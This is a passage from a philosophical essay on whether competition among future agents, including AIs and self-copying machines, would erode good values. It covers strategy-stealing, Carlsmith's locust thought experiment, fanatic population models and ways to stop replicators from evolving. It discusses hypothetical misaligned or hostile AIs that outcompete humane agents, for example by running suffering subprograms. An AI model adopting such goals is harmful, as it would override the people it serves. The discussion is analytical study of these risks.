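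Dai also doubted that an AI that defers to people could match one that doesn't. It would go along with its users' mistakes, and they might be unable to recognise or approve a subtle plan. Christiano answered that the users need not give detailed orders and could simply ask it to "acquire flexible influence that I can use to get what I want". Dai replied that the two AIs would then be running different searches, because only one has a long-term goal to plan for. Christiano agreed. The deferring AI would look for a plan that is useful for many different long-term goals, and he was assuming that such a plan can do about as well. That seems reasonable for money and territory, which are useful to almost anyone, but it is less obvious for a plan that gains its advantage by using up things people would later have wanted.

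### When the rival wants the waste

Carlsmith's reply builds on his complaint about Alexander's essay. Negative-sum competition, such as an arms race, leaves every participant worse off than an available agreement would. His other example is a race to colonise space in which everyone burns resources to go faster, although all would prefer to go slower. Suppose two civilisations will each reach 50 galaxies whether both travel slowly or both race. If they travel slowly, each burns 5 as fuel and keeps 45. If they race, each burns 30 and keeps 20. They race because each fears being the only one that doesn't. Both would gain from a treaty they could trust, and Carlsmith hopes better technology will make such promises easier to keep, though enforcing them is itself a problem.

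If one of the civilisations were a locust, it would count the 30 burnt galaxies as a success, so a treaty to burn fewer would offer it nothing. If it loved building weapons, an agreement to limit them would fail for the same reason. Carlsmith compares offering to cooperate with such an agent to offering to cooperate with a leopard. The comparison may be slightly too strong, since a locust that wanted to grow for a very long time could accept a border if war would slow it down. But the border wouldn't stop it from burning everything on its own side.

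Copying the locust doesn't solve the problem if burning each galaxy gives the locust a slight lead in the race to the next. The music lover could then keep up only by burning the galaxies it meant to fill with music, and a paperclip maximiser would face the same problem.

Carlsmith separates this from the weakness of human workers. A parent who hires a security guard to protect their child supplies the values, while the guard supplies the labour. People could likewise hire AIs that compete far better than they can and still direct the results towards human ends. But even if the AIs did exactly what their employers wanted, those wants might be a handicap in competition.

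### Moves that a good agent can't copy

The locust is an extreme case, and Carlsmith lists several more familiar ones. A rival may be willing to lie, cheat and steal when a good agent is not. Or the most competitive strategy may involve suffering, exploitation or tyranny, so that copying it would mean creating some of the evils the good agent wants to prevent. Dai suggested that a hostile AI could run enormous numbers of suffering subprograms, either because this was efficient or to stop decent agents from copying it. Christiano was unsure whether it was possible to block imitation deliberately like this. Carlsmith takes little comfort from the recent success of liberal countries, because in a hundred years or so countries have tried only a small part of the space of possible political strategies.

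How serious these handicaps are depends on the good agent's ethics. Someone who judges acts only by their total consequences might accept a limited wrong now to secure a galaxy of happy people later, but someone who thinks lying or torture is always forbidden can't do either for that reason. As Carlsmith points out, it is no surprise that the assumption comes from a broadly consequentialist tradition, whose members picture themselves competing with paperclip maximisers that differ from them only in what they finally build.

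Good agents may also be easier to threaten if they care about biological humans. An enemy could threaten to release a plague or wreck the ecosystems humans need, whereas a machine that wants only paperclips has no humans to protect. Christiano listed this weakness himself. He thought people could go into cold storage until the danger passed if necessary, though most would hate a world in which they had to. He also noted that machines could turn out to be more vulnerable than humans, because they depend on complicated infrastructure of their own.

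Agents that don't mind what their successors want can copy and modify themselves without checking for value drift, which saves the resources those checks would use. If checking slowed an agent's growth by 1%, careless rivals would slowly crowd it out, just as locust-like replicators would. Carelessness would spread if the careless agents' descendants inherited it, but the agents' own goals might not, since their descendants could come to want almost anything. Christiano worried much less about ordinary drift between human generations. He felt that each generation owes the next the freedom it received, and he saw a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, so that people could choose whether to hand over control at all.

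Persuasion is harder to defend against, because people can't avoid it without avoiding conversation. It may be easier to win people over to a simple ideology, such as making the universe as complex as possible, than to a subtle view of what is good. If so, people with the subtle view have no equally effective way to win others over. If an AI's goal is to do whatever a particular person wants, an enemy can change that goal by talking to the person, without having to defeat the AI.

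Haste can be an advantage for similar reasons. An agent that never asks whether its strategy causes suffering can start earlier than one that stops to check, even if it would have been appalled by the answer. A commenter on Carlsmith's talk added that a race to launch space probes could penalise everyone who wanted time to reflect. The commenter also raised vacuum decay, a hypothetical collapse of empty space into a more stable state, which might allow someone with very few resources to destroy everything. Christiano had considered recklessness in general and thought it was a minor problem. It seemed to him much harder to cause extinction by accident than on purpose, though he allowed that future technology could change this.

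Christiano's remedy for several of these problems is to separate deliberation from competition. In a later post, *Decoupling deliberation from competition*, he imagined two people, Alice and Bob, whose AIs earn money, fight and keep them safe while they work out what they want. Once they have decided, they tell the AIs how to use what the AIs have won. He didn't expect the separation to work fully for persuasion, because the same conversation can be both honest inquiry and manipulation.

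Dai replied that people may have learned to reason well only because those who reasoned badly lost out in competition, and guessed that more than half of all potential value could be lost to failures of deliberation. Christiano guessed a loss of 10% from failures that the wisest people alive could avoid and another 10% from harder ones. He thought competition might prevent about half of the easier failures and few of the rest. On his figures, sheltering people from competition might mean losing about 5% of potential value, a modest loss if competition would otherwise determine their values. Neither offered a way to test these guesses.

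### Choosing the rival

A member of Carlsmith's audience objected that many of these failures could affect bad agents too. They may also have rules they won't break, fragile dependants, or things they can't bear to destroy. Carlsmith agreed that his method was "a little cheat-sy". He can pick any opponent from the whole space of possible values to show that good values have a disadvantage, and it would be very surprising if none of those opponents had an advantage. The locust is a particularly convenient choice because he supposes that it wants to do, for its own sake, what everyone else would agree not to do.

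He counts this as a reason for hope. The process that produces real competitors may never produce the ones that good agents should fear, and if only a few kinds are dangerous, people might need to prevent only those. But competition could still shift agents gradually towards locust values, even if nobody deliberately chose those values. Whether that happens depends on how much agents' values vary and whether their successors inherit the variations. And if any serious contest rewards ruthlessness, the worry about moral constraints hardly depends on which opponent good agents face.

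### Patient fanatics

Christiano's argument has a different weakness even if every agent can copy every other. Crawford (2024), in *Should we expect the future to be good?*, breaks it into three premises: that those who care most about the future will have outsized influence on it, that their values are close to Christiano's, and that a future shaped by such people will be good. Crawford disputes all of them, and tests the first two with a standard equation from evolutionary game theory:

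dxᵢ/dt = xᵢ (fᵢ − f̄)

Here xᵢ is a group's share of the population, fᵢ is the rate at which the group spreads, and f̄ is the population's average rate. A group's share grows when it spreads faster than average and shrinks when it spreads more slowly. If people who care about the long run and share Christiano's values start at 1% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.5, compared with 1 for everyone else, they reach 60% within ten units of time, which could be years or decades, and eventually approach 100%.

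The result changes when Crawford adds fanatics, people who care just as much about the distant future but have a very different vision of it, such as Nazis or religious extremists. They start at 0.2% of the population and spread at a rate of 1.8. The people with good values climb to just over 20% and then decline, because the fanatics, by then about half of the population, have pushed the average rate above 1.5. The most patient people win, as Christiano said they would, but they are the fanatics rather than the people he had in mind.

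This depends on the fanatics keeping their lead, and Crawford finds it implausible that they always would. In another run of the model, the good group starts at 5% of the population and spreads steadily at a rate of 1.5, while ten fanatical groups share the rest. The fanatical groups take turns surging at a rate of 2, while the other nine fall back to 0.8. Some fanatical group is always spreading faster than the good one, but after each fanatical group has surged once, the good group makes up over 90% of the population. Movements that surge in a crisis and then decline would therefore be much less dangerous than ones that keep growing.

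It is hard to say which kind the future will contain. Fanatics have simple messages, fierce loyalty and fewer scruples about seizing power, and they do well when people are frightened. Their opponents may reason better and find it easier to cooperate. But people who care about the whole future also have more reason to hesitate before drastic action, since they know how much is at stake, how little they can foresee and how wrong their own values may be. Someone who cares only about the next few years can change the distant future by accident. Crawford's example is Donald Trump withdrawing the United States from the Paris climate agreement. The paper's conclusion is that we should be deeply uncertain, not that the future will be bad.

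Crawford's fanatics challenge Christiano's optimism more than they support gray goo. A fanatic who wants a galaxy of temples has to stop expanding at some point to build them, so he has the same disadvantage against a locust as the music lover. The temples might even be full of people who enjoy being there. If strategy-stealing works, both kind and fanatical planners should keep roughly the shares they began with, and the result could be a mix of good, bad and peculiar places.

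### What would settle the dispute

Some of the disagreement is about how much influence each group has now. Crawford suggests that surveys of people's values and wealth could give a reasonable estimate of this, although not of how fast each group will spread. If strategy-stealing holds, the starting shares of influence matter most, so we would learn a good deal from such surveys.

Other parts are engineering questions. One is how much growth an agent gives up to keep its values fixed through many rounds of copying and redesign. Another is whether an agent limited to plans its designers could approve of is much weaker than one with no such limit. If both handicaps are close to zero, Dai's objections lose most of their force. Christiano's approximation fails badly if either handicap is even 1% per generation and the contest is long.

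The threat from locusts depends on two questions of physics: whether burning a galaxy helps anyone reach or conquer the next one, and whether a settled galaxy can be defended with few resources. Carl Shulman has studied the first question for space probes. If waste gives no lasting advantage and defence takes few resources, good agents can take their share, hold it and start to enjoy it, and the contest ends early enough to make postponing enjoyment worthwhile. People often tell Carlsmith they are confident that defence will win in space, but he doesn't share their confidence. A commenter on his talk put the probability at about 80%, and so estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose about 20% of the future's expected value.

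## The views that pure competition would leave some value, or suffering

Carlsmith finds it plausible that the result would be very bad if defence in space failed and the locusts won everything, but he also thinks people may be too quick to call such a world worthless. He asks how many of the things most people value are so closely tied to power that an agent couldn't drop them without losing the competition. He sets aside one easy way to approve of such a world, which is to admire strength and growth for their own sake.

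### What a locust might have to keep

Knowledge seems most likely to survive competition, since locusts need it to build spacecraft and outwit their rivals. But a locust has no obvious reason to find out how its ancestors lived or to prove a theorem that nobody will apply. It might still do some of this, because nobody can tell in advance which inquiries will be useful. Carlsmith said after the talk that he had become interested in whether growing knowledge and intelligence might be valuable in themselves.

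Carlsmith is more doubtful about beauty. Some people think beauty is simply good function, as in a gazelle made beautiful by selection for speed. He replies that missiles are "not actually that beautiful" and that factories are only okay. The gazelle may also be an unrepresentative example, since selection produced tapeworms too.

There is a better case that cooperation would survive. *Coopetition in Biology, Economics, and Artificial Intelligence* (2009), by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, describes the history of life as one of increasing levels of cooperation. It says two agents may cooperate because their goals support each other, because they can avoid getting in each other's way, or because at least one of them feels compassion for the other. Competition can sustain the first two kinds of cooperation, since both sides benefit. Compassion is less secure. Carlsmith, responding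 to the hope that love will survive because it is useful, says that being nice to people who can help you is compatible with neglecting the weak. A locust might keep its agreements with its equals and still dismantle a planet whose inhabitants had nothing to offer. Much of what people value in love is that it continues when the loved one is no longer useful, and competition is least likely to preserve that part.

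Variety might survive if competitors keep adapting to one another and no single design wins. Carlsmith imagines something like a teeming ecosystem, which would at least not be monotonous. Pleasure and consciousness would matter much more than variety, and whether they would last depends on whether minds work better with them.

A member of the audience suggested that locusts might have goods of their own that no human would think of. Carlsmith replied cautiously that any particular thing is unlikely to arise by accident, so there would have to be some reason why power would bring these goods with it. He could imagine one such reason. If people thought harder about what they value, they might find that evolution had shaped their concepts more than they had realised, and revise those concepts towards whatever evolution favours. He called this a very particular way of making one's values precise,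 and it comes close to changing the standard of value so that locusts meet it.

He himself compares it with nature today, which some people love, some find appalling and others see as a mixture of both. He adds that the locusts would still have wars.

### Does winning make the winner good?

Bostrom argues that being fitter does not make a species more deserving of the universe. If a plague killed every mammal, the germs would have proved fitter, but their victory would not be a good thing. He thinks few people would say outright that locusts deserve the universe more than we do if they are fitter, but that many may half believe it, out of deference to the natural order or a feeling that might makes right.

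This refutes the idea that winning is enough. It is harder to refute the view of Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a French Jesuit priest and palaeontologist, that evolution is heading towards the good. In *The Atomism of Spirit* (1941), he argued that matter grows more complex, from subatomic particles to living cells, and that consciousness grows with it as separate things unite. The process ends at what he called the Omega point, a supreme consciousness that joins everything. In *The Transformation and Continuation in Man of the Mechanism of Evolution* (1951), he argued that technology and closer social bonds were continuing this process towards a perfected global mind.

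Teilhard believed that God guarantees the direction of evolution. In *The Christian Phenomenon*, the epilogue to his book *The Phenomenon of Man*, he writes that Christ enters the world to direct "the general ascent of consciousnesses". *The Cosmo-Mystic* explains that Teilhard identified the Omega of evolution with the Christ of revelation. If competition was God's means of perfecting consciousness and love, it could hardly destroy them.

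Carlsmith, who read Teilhard and disliked the book, recalls with amusement a passage saying that an asteroid can't wipe us out because God wants us to reach Omega. Teilhard sounds less serene in *The End of the Species*, which describes extinction as something "in the marrow of our bones" and urges readers to open their eyes to it. Without the theology, his argument rests on the trend so far, and Bostrom's point about lucky planets makes that trend weak evidence.

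The philosopher Nick Land also welcomes the winners, but without appealing to God. He argues against the orthogonality thesis, Bostrom's claim that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. In a blog post called *Against Orthogonality*, which Pollack quotes and criticises in *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Land starts from the drives that almost any agent needs, whatever its goals, such as self-preservation, efficiency, creativity and the acquisition of resources. He claims that these are the only real purposes, because "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an instrumental value". A terminal value is something an agent wants for its own sake, an instrumental value is something it wants as a means, and hypertrophy is overgrowth. On this account, parents love their children because love once helped to spread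 genes.

Land regards intelligence as the greatest of these drives. He thinks a mind that keeps improving itself will beat one that has to serve some outside goal, so he expects intelligence to end up pursuing intelligence. He also defends this as desirable, using a story in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that will make him vastly more intelligent but may change his values in ways he can't foresee. If Gandhi refuses, he must trust something else over intelligence to tell him what is right, and Land thinks he can't argue for that without relying on intelligence. On this view, whatever we want, we should first want a better mind to work out how to get it.

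Gandhi has more options than Land allows. He could look for a safer pill, or first spend some years working out which changes to his values he would count as improvements. The historical premise doesn't establish Land's conclusion either. If parental love began as a means and is now an end, nature has produced at least one real purpose beyond the basic drives. The origin of a value also doesn't settle whether it deserves our loyalty.

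The argument from competition also does not refute Bostrom's thesis, which is about which minds could exist, not which would win. Bostrom allows that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Land's forecast is close to that of the pessimists. He and they both expect selection to discard goals that get in the way of growth, but they disagree about whether this would be bad.

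Pollack sides with human attachments, which Land calls "monkey business", whether or not there are purposes beyond nature. If there are, our sense of justice and love may be a glimpse of them. If there are none, nothing obliges us to adopt nature's purposes, and we are free to choose the health and happiness of human societies, or simply to love our neighbours.

Other writers welcome machine successors, or at least a universe filled with intelligence. *Paperclips can't fight back* quotes the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who expected "dumb" matter to become "exquisitely sublime forms of intelligence" and called this the universe's ultimate destiny. Cosmists support building powerful AI even if it ends humanity, because they think stopping evolution at the human level would be a cosmic tragedy. Some of Land's present-day admirers argue that paperclips are a dead end, but that a growing intelligence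 can keep discovering new kinds of value, as human minds did when they went beyond the drives that evolution gave them.

That is a fair description of human history, but humans had resources to spare for what they discovered. Under the competition that the pessimists describe, a locust that discovered a new art form would fall behind if it stopped to practise it. An intelligent locust may not even want to. Tomasik (2011), in *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering*, discusses the related hope that a superintelligence would discover the moral truth and act on it. He doubts that such a truth exists, and points out that many brilliant people know what farm animals go through and still eat meat.

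Teilhard and Land can both reply to Bostrom that they did not have a plague in mind, but they would then be admitting that they value consciousness or intelligence rather than victory. They would have as much reason as anyone to mourn if mindless replicators outcompeted every thinking being.

### A market with no people in it

A questioner at Carlsmith's talk thought Carlsmith had picked the wrong model of competition. The questioner argued that AI will spread through markets, where competition rewards goodness because firms compete by giving customers what they want. This argument appeals especially to people who judge a world by how far its inhabitants get what they want.

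Carlsmith answered that a market responds to demand in proportion to the wealth behind it. He imagined an economy of unconscious agents in which one wants as many staples as possible and another wants paperclips. They trade, build factories, and do very well by the standard of their own preferences. Someone who cares about conscious beings may see nothing of value there. Counting every preference equally raises a different problem, because it means counting the preferences of sadists.

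Suppose locusts own 999 of every 1,000 units of wealth and music lovers own the other one. If all stars cost the same, the music lovers can buy at most one star in a thousand, and the market will supply fuel tanks and concert halls in roughly the same proportions. If the music lovers' share of wealth falls to a millionth, concert halls will become correspondingly rarer. The market supplies what those who still have money after selection want, and it does not restore preferences that selection has removed.

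Even on the preference view, a future full of locusts may not have much value. The staple maker and the paperclip maker can both gain from a trade, but two locusts that each want to consume the same galaxy can't both succeed. In a universe crowded with agents that have limitless appetites, most would go without most of what they want. An unfeeling machine may also lack preferences in the sense that matters. A thermostat acts to keep a room at 20°C, but few people think that opening a window wrongs it.

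### Worse than an empty universe

If locusts can feel anything, they might feel pain. Brian Tomasik, who gives priority to reducing suffering, thinks that a highly optimised civilisation could produce suffering as a by-product. Some learning algorithms may resemble the pain systems in our brains closely enough to suffer, and if they are useful, "profit and power may take precedence over pity". Scientists might simulate evolution on countless planets, including animals that mostly die in pain soon after birth. Rival AIs planning a war might simulate huge numbers of possible battles in enough detail that the simulated soldiers could suffer.

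A universe of paperclips could still contain suffering. Tomasik expects an intelligent paperclip maximiser to experiment on sentient creatures and to need huge numbers of possibly sentient robots to run its mines and factories. The same reasoning applies to locusts, which also need science and labour, but not to a mindless goo.

Much of his argument is about scale. Life on a planet captures only a tiny fraction of its star's energy, and a civilisation that captured more could run far more minds. Earth intercepts about one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so if a civilisation used all of the Sun's light, total suffering could rise even if suffering per unit of energy fell a billionfold.

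Tomasik estimates about a 70% chance that space colonisation by humans or their descendants would cause more suffering than it prevents. The estimate covers futures that humans control, so it is not a forecast about unrestrained competition, although he thinks that competition could distort humane values beyond recognition. It also leaves out happiness, so a colonisation wave that produced a trillion contented lives and one wretched one would count as an increase in suffering. Someone who cares about happiness as well as suffering could accept Tomasik's whole argument and still think that space colonisation would do more good than harm.

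Gómez-Emilsson asks which feelings would help a mind to compete. In the best case, minds motivated by different degrees of pleasure would outperform all others, and pure replicators would fill the universe with bliss because it was efficient. He says that such luck would probably make him believe in a benevolent God. In the worst case, only suffering would give an advantage. Selection would then leave only beings that felt nothing and beings in torment, and he thinks that we should work together to stop evolution.

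He considers a mixture much more likely, with pleasure useful for some tasks and pain for others. That seems a reasonable starting point, since animals shaped by evolution already feel both. But it leaves open the proportions, which would largely determine how good or bad the outcome is. He would like to know in advance which tasks favour pleasure, so that people could promote the technologies and ways of life that rely on those tasks, though he warns that the research could be extremely dangerous.

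His essay also quotes a more optimistic forecast from the philosopher David Pearce, who expects parents to choose genes for happier children once they can, so that selection increases happiness. The mechanism is real, but it works because parents already care how their children feel, whereas a pure replicator designing its next copy would not care how that copy feels.

### Unseen beauty and the weight of pain

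Even if we knew exactly what the locusts' world would contain, people would disagree about its worth. In *Principia Ethica* (1903), the philosopher G. E. Moore asks the reader to imagine two worlds that nobody will ever see. One is full of beautiful mountains, rivers and sunsets, and the other is a heap of filth. Moore thought it would be better for the beautiful world to exist. Later in the book, he added that unseen beauty is worth very little compared with the enjoyment of it. By the time he wrote *Ethics* (1912), he thought that nothing is good in itself unless it includes some feeling.

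If Moore's first opinion was right, a world of unfeeling locusts could have some value, and Bostrom's "uninhabited society" of brilliant unconscious structures would not be worthless by definition. But the same opinion gives value to the stars and nebulae that already exist. The locusts would leave the universe worse than they found it unless their machines were at least as beautiful as the galaxies they consumed. The value of knowledge for its own sake is a better reason to approve of the locusts, because an untouched galaxy contains no knowledge.

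The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky holds a stricter view, that human value has several parts and that losing just one could make the future worthless. His examples are boredom, contact with reality and consciousness. Without boredom, people might replay one perfect experience forever. By this standard, even locusts in constant bliss might be worth almost nothing. In the essay series *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI*, Carlsmith replies that several of his friends would be content with endless repetition or pleasant illusions, and that nobody has shown they would change their minds on reflection.

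In the same essay, he notes that two similar moralities can lead to very different futures. Classical utilitarians, who want the greatest balance of happiness over suffering, and negative utilitarians, who want the least suffering, often think alike and write for the same blogs. But if each group could remake the universe, classical utilitarians would fill it with bliss, while negative utilitarians would leave it empty.

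People who weigh pleasure and pain differently would also disagree about a locust world with mixed feelings. If it contained 60 units of pleasure and 40 of pain, someone who weighs the two equally would score it +20, someone who counts pain double would score it −20, and someone who counts only pain would score it −40. The score becomes negative once pain counts more than 1.5 times as much as pleasure, which is not an extreme position.

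| World | Only experience counts, pleasure and pain equally | Unseen beauty also counts | Satisfied preferences count | Only suffering counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched stars, no life | Neutral | Good | Neutral | Neutral |
| Mindless goo | Neutral | Probably worse than the stars it consumed | Neutral | Neutral |
| Unfeeling locusts | Neutral | Probably worse than the stars they burned | Depends on whether their goals count and how many succeed | Neutral |
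| Locusts with 60 units of pleasure and 40 of pain | Good | Good, less the beauty they destroyed | Depends on how many succeed | Bad |
| Locusts mostly in pain | Bad | Bad | Depends on how many succeed | Very bad |

To a negative utilitarian, who counts only suffering, gray goo is as good as any world in the table because it contains no suffering. Proof that every successful competitor must be conscious would therefore alarm a negative utilitarian, though it would reassure anyone who expects the competitors' pleasures to outweigh their pains.

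## Whether exact copying would stop replicators from evolving

All these futures depend on selection, which requires differences between replicators. A machine that copied itself without error would have identical descendants, and only luck could make one of them multiply faster than another. If digital technology allows copying this exact, evolution might stop, and the fear that competition will remove everything of value might come from a bad analogy with biology.

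### Selection as a quantity

Perry Metzger, a computer scientist, once compared getting rid of Darwinian evolution to getting rid of gravity. Metzger thought there would be selection pressure wherever resources are limited and several competitors can pass on their characteristics. Yudkowsky (2007), in *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices*, asked how much pressure there would be, and turned for an answer to a formula by George Price, a chemist and science journalist who had taken up evolutionary theory. In full, the Price equation is

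Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)

Here z is any measurable characteristic, z̄ is its average in the population, and Δz̄ is the change in that average from one generation to the next. A parent's w is its number of offspring divided by the average number, and Δz is the difference in z between a parent and its offspring. The first term, the covariance of w and z, measures selection. It is positive when parents with more of the characteristic tend to have more offspring. The second term, the average of Δz weighted by the parents' w, measures imperfect inheritance.

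Take ten machines that each wear out after copying themselves. Five are slow and leave two copies each, and five are fast and leave three. Score a fast machine as 1 and a slow one as 0, so that z̄ is the fast machines' share, which starts at 0.5. The average number of copies is 2.5, so w is 1.2 for a fast machine and 0.8 for a slow one. The covariance is the average of w times z, minus the product of their averages:

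(0.5 × 1.2) − (1 × 0.5) = 0.1

If every copy is perfect, the second term is zero and the fast share rises from 50% to 60%. A direct count gives the same result, since 15 of the 25 new machines are fast. If one in five copies of a fast machine is slow instead, the second term becomes 0.5 × 1.2 × (−0.2), or −0.12, which more than cancels the effect of selection. The fast share then falls to 48%, even though fast machines still have more offspring.

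The Price equation follows from definitions and predicts nothing until someone supplies the numbers. *Price's equation made clear* (Gardner 2020) defends it as a general account of what selection is. The covariance equals the variance of the characteristic multiplied by the slope of fitness against that characteristic. In the example, this is 0.25 × 0.4. If all ten machines are fast, the variance is zero and there is no selection, however scarce resources are.

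Exact copying therefore stops new differences from appearing, but it also sets the second term to zero, so existing differences reach the next generation intact.

### Yudkowsky's conditions

Companies fit Metzger's description because they compete for limited resources, occasionally spin off children, and sometimes die. But much of a company's character comes from its leaders, who can't be copied, so a spin-off may not be much like its parent. If each new company kept half of what made its parent distinctive, a great-great-grandchild would keep a sixteenth, and selection could never build on more than a few generations of success. DNA is copied with about one error per hundred million letters per generation, so a gene with a 3% advantage can last the 768 generations that Yudkowsky allows for it to spread, and other genes can then come to depend on it.

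Bankruptcy does remove bad companies, just as we see few of the stars that burn out quickly. But a star that happens to burn for longer doesn't pass the trait on to other stars, and one round of removal can't build anything intricate. Yudkowsky credits the intricate parts of companies to the people who designed them. He concludes that selection will build complex adaptations if all of these conditions hold:

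- there are things that replicate;
- their characteristics vary substantially;
- their rates of reproduction vary substantially;
- the characteristics and the rates stay correlated;
- offspring inherit the characteristics accurately over many generations;
- new individuals frequently make up a significant fraction of the breeding population;
- all of this stays true through many rounds.

One commenter pointed to Eric Beinhocker's argument in *The Origin of Wealth* that business plans evolve even if companies don't. Another doubted that plans pass between minds accurately enough for that. The listed conditions are fairly uncontroversial, but they are conditions for evolving complex adaptations, and selection can do a good deal of harm without producing such adaptations.

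### A hundred-thousandth of a second

Self-copying nanomachines could inherit their instructions almost perfectly for thousands of generations, so they would meet the inheritance condition that companies fail. But they might lack variation. Yudkowsky imagines a machine that copies itself every 1,000 seconds, and a variant that needs one less carbon atom and takes 999.99999 seconds. The trait correlates perfectly with speed, but selection depends on covariance, which is tiny here because the speeds hardly differ.

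A single machine and its copies would have to double in number about 266 times to reach 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the visible universe. In the time the ordinary type takes to double 266 times, the variant doubles 266.00000266 times. Its numbers relative to the ordinary type therefore grow by a factor of 2 to the power 0.00000266, an increase of about two parts in a million. If the two types began in equal numbers, the variant would end with 50.00005% of the total.

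A variant with only a small advantage could still take over if copying never had to stop. If half the machines died every 1,000 seconds, making room for new copies, the variant could go from one in a million machines to outnumbering the rest a million to one in about 126,000 years, and the Sun will last for billions. Yudkowsky's argument still holds because the copying would stop. At 1,000 seconds each, 266 doublings take three days, and the machines would run out of atoms long before that. A new machine could then appear only when an old one broke down, and machines made of diamond might need repair only when an asteroid hit them. Yudkowsky thinks that less than one generation might pass after the goo finished eating the Earth and before the Sun died.

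This argument is convincing for goo with no rivals, but less so for replicators at war, because they would keep destroying one another and freeing material for new copies.

### Making every mistake fatal

Engineers could also try to stop variants from arising. In 2000 the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, published guidelines that recommend encrypting a replicator's instructions so that "any replication error will randomize its blueprint". In an unencrypted blueprint, a one-bit error might change only the length of one rod, and although most such changes would harm the replicator, a few might help it. With a suitable cipher, a one-bit error in the encrypted file turns the decrypted blueprint into nonsense, so the machine builds nothing. Each offspring also receives a copy of the original encrypted file rather than a description of its parent's body, so physical defects in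 the parent, such as a crooked arm, don't enter the instructions.

A machine could instead calculate a checksum, a short number derived from its instructions, and stop building if it differs from a stored value. This seems simpler than encryption, but an error might disable the comparison, and the mutant could then carry on copying. If a machine's decryption routine fails, the machine stops because it can't read its instructions.

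Freitas and Merkle, who helped to draft the guidelines, offer broader advice on keeping replicators from evolving. They recommend asexual copying, because sex mixes designs and is a major source of new ones. They also recommend brittle designs, in which small changes reliably stop the replicator from working. Living things are poor models for this, because they evolved through a long series of small workable changes, and more such changes are probably possible. An engineer doesn't have to reach a design in small steps, so can choose one that any small change would break.

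They also prefer blueprints, which describe the finished parts, to recipes, which list the building steps. Von Neumann chose a recipe because he wanted his self-copying machine to be able to evolve. A change in an early step can transform the whole machine, while a change in a late one adjusts a detail, so recipes allow a wider range of variations than blueprints do. Drexler concluded that building a replicator able to evolve would be a "distinct and challenging goal". A later version of the guidelines, *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development* (Jacobstein, 2006), describes machines that carry no instructions of their own and have to wait for encrypted broadcasts.

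Software needs a gentler method, since few people would want a copied mind to be destroyed because one bit was wrong. Error-correcting codes repair mistakes by storing information redundantly. Suppose copying flips one bit in a million at random, and a mind takes up a trillion bits. A plain copy would contain about a million errors. If the system stores every bit three times and uses the majority value, an error survives only where at least two of the three have flipped, which leaves about three errors in the whole mind. With five copies of each bit, only about one mind in 100,000 would contain any error. Real codes achieve similar reliability with less storage. Bostrom adds that the operators could compare an upload with the original several times before running it.

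A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay called encryption a substantial competitive handicap, because a machine has to keep decrypting its instructions and can't adapt when a parasite or a change in its surroundings threatens it. Another commenter replied that bacteria need burdensome defences only because they live among other things that evolve, and that artificial replicators could make a fresh start, though this would work only if everyone did the same. Freitas and Merkle themselves warn of a "temptation" to let hardware evolve, since it would probably gain new abilities faster than centrally planned machines.

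### Faults that bypass the blueprint

Encryption protects the instructions but not the arms that carry them out. If a faulty arm builds other arms with the same fault, the fault can spread even while every blueprint stays perfect. Yudkowsky compares such faults to prions, misfolded proteins that make normal proteins misfold too. He accepts that the faults could be inherited but doubts that they would change the speed of copying much. In his example of a lucky case, the machine saves a hundred-thousandth of a second.

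Real prions evolve more than this comparison suggests. Weissmann (2012), in *Mutation and Selection of Prions*, describes experiments with mouse prions growing in cultured cells. In one population, about 0.5% of the prions were resistant to a drug called swainsonine before any exposure to it. When the researchers exposed drug-sensitive populations to swainsonine, resistant prions took over within a few rounds of growth, and the sensitive kind returned after they withdrew the drug. They also started new populations, each from as close as possible to a single sensitive prion. Most of these developed the ability to become resistant after 31 to 86 doublings, although at least one of nine still lacked it after 116. Throughout, the protein's folded shape changed while its chemical sequence stayed the same. *Direct Observation of Competing Prion Protein Fibril Populations with Distinct Structures*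 reports that fibres of different shapes competed under identical conditions, and concludes that prions meet the requirements for Darwinian evolution without any genes.

So an inherited fault in assembly can greatly affect reproduction. This may not be true of a nanomachine, because proteins are flexible and can settle into many shapes, whereas a stiff mechanical part may have only one shape that works.

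Inherited faults might also just wear a lineage out. Kowald (2016), in *Why is there no von Neumann probe on Ceres?*, models space probes that build slightly worse copies of themselves in each generation. After n generations, the quality of a probe is

S(n) = qⁿ

where q is the fraction of quality that survives each copying. With q at 0.95, quality falls below 10% after 45 generations. Kowald assumes that copying fails at that point, so probes that travel five light-years per generation never get beyond 225 light-years from home. Nothing in this process requires an error in the software.

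Kowald accepts that engineers could build a probe accurate enough to avoid the collapse, but thinks they wouldn't want to. Accuracy requires more inspection and equipment, which slows copying, and builders who live for a few thousand years at most would care mainly about nearby stars. A replicator whose goal was to spread forever would have different priorities. The model also gives every lineage the same q. If some probes lost only 1% per generation, they would last about 229 generations. If their copies inherited this accuracy, only the accurate copiers would remain far from home, so selection would have improved the copying. *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025) argues that several layers of error correction and a limit on the number of generations could together prevent both breakdown and evolution.

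### Broken brakes and old differences

A limit on generations can fail. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay imagined nanomachines that copy themselves until a separate circuit tells them to stop. A single heritable mutation that disables the circuit could start an exponential goo. Suppose a billion machines have stopped as intended and one has not. If its descendants double every 1,000 seconds, they outnumber the rest after 30 doublings, or a little over eight hours. This population has very little variation, but that variation has a large effect on reproduction because the other machines aren't copying at all. Yudkowsky's conditions for complex adaptations don't apply, since the mutation disables existing machinery rather than adding any.

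Good design could deal with most of this. If the plan for the brake is part of the encrypted blueprint, an error that removed the brake would ruin the whole machine. If an accident smashed the brake on one machine, its offspring would still have working brakes, so the damaged machine would add copies one at a time instead of starting a chain of doublings. The risk remains if engineers attach the brake as a separate module, or if machines with faulty brakes tend to build copies with faulty brakes.

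Encryption does not help against types that exist from the start. The same commenter mentioned space colonisers who use up the cosmic commons, the space resources that nobody owns yet. They might be very rare at first, yet come to dominate the frontier without becoming more complex. Bostrom's eager self-copiers would be another such type, like the drug-resistant prions that were present before anyone applied the drug.

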